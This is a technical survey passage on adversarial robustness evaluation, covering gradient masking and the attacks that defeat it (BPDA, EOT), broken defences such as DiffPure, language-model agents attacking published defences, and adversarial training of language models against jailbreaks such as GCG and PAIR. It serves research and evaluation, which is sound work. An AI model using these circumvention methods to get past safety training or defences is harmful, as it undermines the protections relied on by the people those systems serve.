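| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

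Networks trained against a single norm reached at most 3.7% accuracy against the union on MNIST and 27.5% on CIFAR-10, so all three methods helped. MAX would find the exact worst case in the union if each of its attacks found the worst case in its own norm, which suggests that its weakness lies in those attacks. On MNIST, the thresholding filters again made gradient attacks overstate robustness. Nearly all the networks that Maini and colleagues trained kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop.

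Two of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks show why training ends up masking gradients. Under ℓ2 PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy and the network trained on ℓ2 PGD had 74.7%. Under all ℓ2 attacks together, their accuracies were 11.3% and 71.8%. Hiding the gradient therefore gives a lower training loss against ℓ2 PGD than real ℓ2 robustness does. The network trained only on ℓ2 attacks happened to reach the solution with the higher training loss, which was a much better defence. When training includes ℓ∞ attacks, the network learns thresholds to resist them, which also hide its ℓ2 gradients. Training against a strong multi-step attack therefore does not rule out gradient masking.

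MSD was also easier to tune. In Maini and colleagues' MNIST search, about 40% of MSD settings gave more than 50% accuracy against the union, while only 10% of MAX settings gave more than 40%. Tramèr and Boneh got 52.4% from MAX with their own settings and a somewhat different set of attacks, so the 42.1% in the table isn't a firm limit for the method.

The computation required by MAX and AVG grows in proportion to the number of perturbation sets. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used 40 attack steps for ℓ∞ and 100 each for ℓ1 and ℓ2, or 240 per image, six times as many as for ℓ∞ alone. At each step, MSD computes one gradient for all the norms but evaluates the loss once for each norm.

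Training against more perturbation sets also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the MSD network had 81.1% clean accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the network trained only against ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh's best network for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had 61.1% accuracy against the union of the two. A single network that matched the networks trained against each attack separately could have reached 66.2%. Their networks also fitted the training data perfectly, which they took as a sign that the networks had memorised the data in the absence of features that withstand both attacks.

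### Attacks that the training left out

A union still excludes mixtures, such as a half-strength rotation combined with half-strength noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested their MAX-trained networks on these:

| Data and sets in training | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
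| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing the two norms added little, and the linear case explains why. If the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by a and the full ℓ1 attack lowers it by b, a mixture with shares β and 1 − β lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. The rule doesn't hold for rotations, because they move features to new positions instead of adding something to them, and the mixture with rotations was clearly stronger.

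Researchers can go on adding sets, but a measure of what people notice might replace the list. Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach, using distances between the features φ that a separate network computes:

$$S(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

If φ resembles human judgement of similarity, this set can include a one-pixel shift and exclude the grey image. The set has no simple projection, however, so each attack step takes more computation. φ is also a network and may have adversarial examples of its own, so S can contain images that look quite different from the original to a person but have nearly the same features. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how closely φ matches human judgement.

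Schott and colleagues tried to avoid choosing S. Their classifier, ABS, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. It kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of up to 1.5 and 78% when the attacker could change 12 pixels, but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.3. A variant that first turns every pixel black or white kept 77% under the ℓ∞ attacks, but only 39% under the ℓ2 attacks. The changes that fooled ABS often made the digit look ambiguous to people too, which is a desirable way for a classifier to fail. ABS didn't scale, though, and a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

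### Whether small perturbations are the right problem

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences had studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected with any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce FGSM, co-wrote the paper. They also asked how a slightly changed image differs, as a security problem, from an ordinary error or from an input that an attacker creates from scratch.

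The small-perturbation model describes an attacker who must start from a given image and keep it looking the same. Few real attackers are under that constraint. Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign or covers part of a face doesn't need the change to be invisible. An attacker who makes an input from scratch doesn't fit the formula, because there is no original x to perturb or label to preserve. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a chosen digit at least 90% probability. Both an ordinary network and the robust network from Mądry and colleagues gave answers this confident for images that no person could recognise.

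The usual reply is that people can check progress only on a precisely stated problem. In the MNIST case, for example, Mądry and colleagues had stated the norm and the budget and published the network, so other groups could show within about two years that the ℓ2 figure was far too high. They could not have run such a check on a claim of security against "realistic attackers". Small perturbations are also a minimum test. An attacker with more freedom can usually make small changes too, so a network that fails against the small set also fails against any larger set that contains it. Li and colleagues similarly argued that robustness in several norms is a minimum requirement for withstanding attackers who face no distance limit.

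This reply justifies precise sets, but a precise set doesn't have to be a norm ball. Biggio's attacker could only add keywords to a PDF file, a precise limit that followed from how such files work. The sets in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* are precise too. Its motion blur test checks all 15 permitted strengths and its lighting test checks 65 brightness levels, so the search is more reliable than PGD in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to a defence that is presented as a security measure but uses a norm ball out of habit.

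Failing a minimum test on a small set of perturbations proves that a network is vulnerable, but doing better on that test may not help against other attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network resisted ℓ∞ changes much better than an ordinarily trained network, but an attacker who could change a few pixels by any amount fooled it more easily.

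## What counts as a broken defence

Whether an attack breaks a defence depends on what the defence's developers claimed. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network failed under ℓ2 attacks, which refuted their claim about the ℓ2 norm but left their ℓ∞ claim standing. A complete claim has four parts:

1. The perturbation set S, including the norm and the budget.
2. The attacker's knowledge, which determines the attacks that count towards the maximum.
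3. The measure of success, such as any wrong label or one chosen label, which determines the loss.
4. The robust accuracy c that the model should keep.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a claim of 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each input by up to 0.031 in ℓ∞ norm.

If an attack respects the first three parts and leaves the model with accuracy A, the true robust accuracy can't be higher than A, so the claim is false if A is below c. A defence is broken when someone shows permitted changes that reduce its accuracy to well below the claimed figure. The evidence is the set of changed images, and anyone who has the model can check that no pixel has changed too much and count the errors, without knowing how the attacker found the images.

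If A is at or above c, the result doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because a better attack might still push accuracy below c. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. However many attacks fail, each gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, and without one we can say at most that a defence has survived every attack so far.

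### One claim and four attacks

Suppose a developer claims 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, for a white-box attacker who wants any wrong label. Four research groups then report attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12% | breaks the defence |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57% | corrects the figure |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 5% | none |
| A printed sticker on the object | 10% | none, but S may be the wrong set |

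The attack that leaves 57% accuracy also proves the claim false, but the network keeps nearly all the robustness that its developer reported. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks led to a similar correction for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, lowering its robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. There is no agreed line between a correction and a break, so researchers could disagree about how to classify a result of 35%.

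The number of test images matters when the measured accuracy is close to the claimed one. On 100 randomly chosen images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a result of 57% would be consistent with the original claim, but 12% would not.

The attack at 16/255 and the sticker both use changes that the developer never claimed to withstand. The sticker may matter more to a customer who bought the network to read traffic signs, because it shows that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't cover a realistic attack. The developer's statement is still true, and the remedy is to choose a different S.

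Athalye and colleagues recommend that evaluators who run several attacks combine the results image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The resulting accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under the best single attack.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They studied nine that claimed white-box robustness without proving it, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They tested each defence under its own threat model, since exceeding its perturbation budget would have been easy and would not have refuted the paper's claim. The attacker knew the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of any random values, but not the values themselves.

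| Method | Data and norm | ε | Obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.005 | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
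| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.005 | vanishing | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.015 | none | 15% |

An ε of 0.031 is about 8/255, and the ℓ2 budgets are averages per pixel. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

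Both of the methods that held up train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47%, no lower than the 45.8% they had reported. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its examples from a previously trained network, kept 15%, close to the 16% its developers had claimed, so it is a weak defence but not a broken one. Defense-GAN kept 55%, but that was less than its developers had claimed. The data sets and budgets differ too much to rank the methods by the last column.

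### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

All three kinds of obfuscation interfere with the search for the inner maximum and leave the maximum itself high.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

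Rounding has the same effect. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel of 0.64 to the nearest tenth, 0.6, and the classifier's margin is 0.65 minus the rounded value. The margin is 0.05, so the answer is correct. The derivative of the rounding step is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet an attacker with ε = 0.03 can raise the pixel to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7 and gives a margin of −0.05.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes its input, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, the derivative of the margin is then −1, so the attacker correctly raises the pixel. If the attacker also uses the stand-in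 to compute the output, the attack works much worse or not at all, because it targets a different model.

The BPDA attack reduced a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy from a reported 50% to 0%. Its developers had also trained a version against their own weaker attack. That version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below that of ordinary PGD training. The encoding had made the training attack weaker, so the network learned less from it.

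Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random values at test time. The gradient for one draw of the randomness may point in the wrong direction for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta,r,x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,r,x,y)\big]$$

Here r stands for the random values. Suppose the average gradient at a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the right sign about 63% of the time, and the average of 25 draws has the right sign about 95% of the time.

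The random resizing and padding defence enlarges each image to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 patterns. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". EOT samples only some of the patterns at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

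Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 to about 600 million. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby, reported 46% accuracy under attack. BPDA replaced this computation with the identity function on the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

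Defense-GAN replaces each input image with the closest one that its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the model's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect, and it altered these examples enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The idea behind the defence therefore offers no protection, and the remaining robustness comes from the imperfect search.

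### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack has failed to find the inner maximum:

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed search |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | More steps should find at least as high a loss |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack |
| Some images survive with no limit on ε | The attacker could swap in an image of another class |
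| Random sampling finds examples that gradient attacks miss | Those examples lie in S, so the maximum is higher |
| A larger ε brings no more success | The larger set contains the smaller one |

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported a sign of a broken defence but did not identify it as one. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

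Masking can also be partial. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that it is hard to tell a real gain in robustness from an increase in the difficulty of the attack, and that a defence may combine the two. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore proposes metrics for the degree of masking, which it contrasts with true robustness, where the decision boundary must lie farther from the data.

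Finding any of the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues shows that an evaluation is unreliable. An evaluation with none of these signs may also be unreliable, because a search can behave consistently and still miss most of the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but later papers used it as a test that a defence could pass.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, supplied a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns the amount of noise during adversarial training. It shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues compared it with the same network without noise, on 100 ImageNet classes and with ε = 4/255:

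| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with 25 averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise in each layer's weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add almost ten points. With averaged gradients (EOT), the noisy network scored more than six points below the plain one, though it was still fairly robust because of adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests, but caution that even this may miss some cases.

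### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack targets a finished defence and uses everything the threat model lets the attacker know about it. If the defence later changes, the attack must change too. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data, which researchers shouldn't use to tune the model. They also ask researchers to release their code and a trained model. Only four of the nine ICLR papers had released both in full at the time.

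In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and others published guidance called *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Some of the co-authors had built defences, including Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Mądry. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) endorses similar advice. It asks researchers to distrust good results, to assume that the attacker knows the defence, and to report the resources an attacker needs to break it.

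Defences continued to fail despite the advice. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more with adaptive attacks. They found that a defence's code was more useful to an attacker than the paper's description of it, and concluded that breaking a defence no longer required new research ideas. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

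### Where a fixed set of attacks misleads

An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and two evaluators may get different results. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, is a standard alternative that needs no tuning, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank networks. It works well for comparing adversarially trained networks that have ordinary structures. A developer can also run it early, since a defence that fails under AutoAttack needs no further testing.

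A good AutoAttack score can be mistaken for the robust accuracy. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, is a clear example. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, and attaches a separate classifier to each of several layers of the network. It then combines the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts each layer's highest score, then subtracts each label's highest score across layers, and keeps the third-highest value for each label.

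The defence looked credible. Changes aimed at the label "cat" produced cat-like features, as they do in networks that really are robust, and AutoAttack left high accuracy. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the published code and attacked 100 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
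|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack with Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from making adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then using them on the real defence. This probably worked because each CrossMax output depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, so a small step that improves only the other scores doesn't change the output. With an average, every layer contributes to the gradient.

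Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack from the original evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack should have succeeded every time, but it succeeded only 60% of the time. Unlike the five warning signs, this test measures the attack against examples that are known to exist, though an attack that finds these examples could still miss others.

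A fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far beyond sampling error, even with only 100 images. The result refutes the claim for the networks that the released code produces. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and a higher figure with it. They released neither those networks nor the code to train them, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them directly.

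Fort found a mistake in an earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues. The attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the result of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Some changes were therefore ten times larger than permitted, so those results did not count as breaking the defence. In the corrected PGD attack, one program saves the attacked images and a separate one checks them against the original defence and data.

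### Purifying images with diffusion models

The most persistent recent dispute is over DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It adds Gaussian noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation as well. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through all these steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the gradient changes with every draw of the noise.

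*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and adds new ones. DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 90%.

| Evaluation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 200 steps and 20 draws per step | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues, 200 steps and 40 draws per step | 45.64% |
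| Li and colleagues, 400 steps and 20 draws per step | 46.16% |

BPDA did worst here, although it had defeated PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion model changes even clean images considerably, so the identity gives the wrong gradient.

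Nie and colleagues used an approximate method for the gradient and tested the defence with AutoAttack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned both choices, since the gradient method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) doubts its reliability on diffusion defences. Both that paper and Li and colleagues instead compute the exact gradient, saving memory by recomputing intermediate results as needed.

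DiffPure's claimed robust accuracy of 71.29% was about 25 points too high, which is too large an error to treat as a minor correction. The remaining accuracy is close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network keeps under AutoAttack, so DiffPure still gives some protection against these attacks. Doubling the number of steps or draws didn't lower the figure further, which suggests that this attack has reached its limit but doesn't rule out a better one.

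A failed attack on such a defence is especially weak evidence of robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a BPDA attack on a diffusion defence, with a separate network as the stand-in. The attack left 69% accuracy on 100 images, and even with a budget of 64/255 it had about the same effect as random noise. An attack that used more computation, run on 64 correctly classified images, then left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images.

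Some developers still present blocking gradients as a benefit. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) credits part of its gain in white-box accuracy to operations that stop gradients from reaching the attacker. But a white-box attacker can rewrite those operations to let the gradient through without changing the network's outputs on S. This weakens the evidence for the paper's claim, though refuting it would take a successful attack.

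### AI agents as attackers

If breaking a defence mostly means applying known techniques carefully, software might be able to do it. AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can. The model gets the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within the budget. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack defences. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

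The agent works through four tasks: run the defended model, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend the attack to PGD. In the first published results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM working on 13, and succeeded with PGD on 11. In one case, a model replaced a step it couldn't differentiate with an invented gradient that summed the pixels. When a defence obfuscated its gradients so that PGD made no progress, the agent never found the remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

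The latest results are those that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July 2025, in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models are almost equal on the simplified code, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. A model's success on the simplified code therefore predicts little about its success on real code. The results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

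A success on the benchmark isn't necessarily a break in the sense used here. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings of some defences. They also count an attack as successful if it pushes accuracy below half the clean accuracy, whatever the developer claimed. An attack that reduced a network's accuracy from 84% to 41% would therefore succeed even if the developer had claimed only 41%. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure left 45.83% accuracy, which refuted the published figure but would just miss the benchmark's threshold of about 45.2%. A failed attack isn't evidence of robustness either, since the agents often fail because they can't get the code to work.

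### Randomised defences

A randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so anyone assessing whether it is broken has to specify how many errors over repeated runs count as a successful attack. If an attacked image gets a wrong label in 90% of runs, an attacker who needs ten errors in ten runs succeeds only 35% of the time. If another image gets a wrong label in 10% of runs, an attacker who needs just one error in ten runs succeeds 65% of the time.

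The formula extends most directly to the average over runs:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta,r,x+\delta,y)\big]\Big]$$

The attacker here knows how the defence draws r but not the value it will draw. This setup fits an attacker with one attempt. For someone who can submit the same image repeatedly, such as a user trying to get past a content filter, the chance of at least one error matters more.

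Athalye and colleagues also used the rule most favourable to the defender, under which an attack succeeds only if all ten runs give a wrong label. Accuracy was still 0% for random resizing and padding, and below 10% for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack that succeeds under this rule also breaks the defence under the other two. Reporting the lowest accuracy over many noisy runs as if it were the average makes any randomised defence look worse than it is.

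### Defences that may refuse an input

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, which introduces a third outcome besides right and wrong. Suppose an attack on 100 images leaves 40 with the correct label, 45 rejected and 15 accepted with a wrong label. An attacker who wants to pass as someone else at a face scanner has succeeded 15 times, but one who wants to stop a vehicle's camera from working has succeeded 60 times, because rejections also count.

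A robustness claim for a defence that uses a detector to reject inputs must state whether a rejection counts as a success for the defender. If it does, the loss is 1 only when the system accepts the input and gives a wrong label, so the attacker must search S for a change that achieves both. The claim must also report the share of clean images that the detector rejects, since a system that rejects every input would otherwise have perfect robust accuracy.

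A detector reported to catch 95% of adversarial examples has usually been tested only on the output of particular attacks. The maximum is taken over every change in S, including those that fool the classifier without resembling the examples that the detector learned from. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. The local intrinsic dimensionality method in the ICLR study was also a detector, based on the distances from an input to its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues didn't need to attack it directly, because it missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, including those made without knowledge of the detector. Its developers had argued that it was hard to evade, but they told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence.

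### Defences that only raise the attacker's cost

Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power. If two models have the same adversarial examples, but finding one takes a second on the first model and ten seconds on the second, they consider the models equally robust. They are also equally robust under the min-max objective, since ρ(θ) doesn't depend on how long the search takes.

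The effort an attack takes does matter in ordinary security, where a lock is useful if picking it takes longer than a burglar has. A developer may therefore claim that no attack succeeds within a stated number of gradient computations or queries. This claim can be tested, and an attack that succeeds within the limit refutes it. But it differs from a claim about robust accuracy and is more fragile, because attacks get easier as methods and hardware improve.

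Diffusion defences make attacks slower, but the figures aren't encouraging for the defender. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure needs 4,000 gradient computations per image (200 × 20), each passing through the whole purification process, against 20 for the PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two data-centre graphics processors for 64 images. That is slow for a researcher who wants to test thousands of images, but an attacker may need only one. The defender has to run the diffusion model on every image that arrives, attacked or not.

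## Applying the min-max view to language models

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Several groups have used adversarial training against jailbreaks, but every part of the formula changes when the input is text.

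Let x be a harmful request, S(x) the set of prompts an attacker may send in its place, and y the model's answer. A judge J(x, y) is 1 if the answer gives the forbidden help and 0 if it doesn't. The adversarial loss then becomes a rate of harmful compliance:

$$H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \Pr_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big(J(x,y)=1\big)\Big]$$

The formula contains a probability because models usually pick each token at random, so the same prompt may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Attacks on randomised image defences can vary in the same way.

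A model that refuses every request has H = 0 but is useless. Evaluators therefore weigh harmful compliance against the rate of needless refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

### Permitted prompts and the search through them

For images, S has to be small, because a large change can alter the right answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a different requirement for language models, which should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. S can then contain every text a user might type, so the attack need not be subtle, and Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistically small changes no longer applies. But this only works for outputs that are unacceptable in any context. A question about lethal drug doses may deserve an answer when it comes from a hospital pharmacist, so the right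 answer there depends on the prompt.

For a language model, the inner maximisation is a search over discrete tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill just 20 positions. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradients guide the search poorly because they describe only the effect of very small changes to those numbers, while replacing a token changes them by a large amount.

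Suppose an embedding is a single number z, the current token is at 0, and the only alternatives are at −1 and 1. The attacker wants to maximise 2 + z − 2z³, which is 2 at the current token. The slope there is positive, which favours the token at 1, but switching to that token lowers the value to 1, while switching to the token at −1 raises it to 3.

Gradient masking also occurs with text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes a classifier of film reviews that had 17.8% accuracy under a standard text attack. Rescaling its scores to make it extremely confident raised this to 54.4% without changing any of its labels on clean reviews. As with defensive distillation, the attack could no longer detect which changes helped, and correcting the confidence removed most of the gain.

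### The judge as part of the loss

The judge's verdict has no useful gradient, so training usually replaces it with the probability of one example harmful reply, ŷ. This surrogate is weaker than cross-entropy is for images, because a low probability for one harmful reply doesn't bound the total probability of harmful replies. A thousand harmful replies with a probability of 0.05% each add up to 50%.

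In testing, the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes distort the measured attack success rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the attack really succeeds 2% of the time, the measured rate is 11.6%, and about five in six of the counted successes are false. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates from manual checks that most of the counted successes in some of its tests were false. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error, in which the classifier passed harmful answers as safe.

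*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attackers can manipulate such judges, and that the judges' robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. In the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges on average did no better than chance on the unusual inputs and outputs that robustness tests produce. An unreliable judge can make the measured attack success rate higher or lower than the true rate, so an attack on a language model doesn't give a firm lower bound on the adversarial loss, whereas an attack on an image model does.

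### A ball around the embeddings

Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2, from early 2024, trained a language model on adversarial text found by searching over tokens. Each adversarial example took 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues reduced this to 20 by perturbing the embeddings instead, which makes the inner problem continuous again and lets a gradient method such as PGD search it. For a prompt with embeddings E(x), the attacker's part is

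$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here y is a refusal in the first expectation and a normal answer in the second. The three terms make the refusal more likely, make the harmful reply ŷ less likely, and preserve ordinary answers. The attacker maximises only the probability of ŷ, while the defender also makes the refusal more likely, so this is a bilevel problem rather than a strict min-max one.

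The term for ŷ can fall without limit, and in early experiments the models overfitted to it and stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs. A second method, CAPO, sets a target for how far the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply should rise above the original model's odds on the unperturbed prompt. In their experiments the target was a factor of e², about 7.4. Training doesn't reward going past the target, so CAPO needs no harmless training data.

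They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with several published attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR:

| Model | GCG succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
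| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

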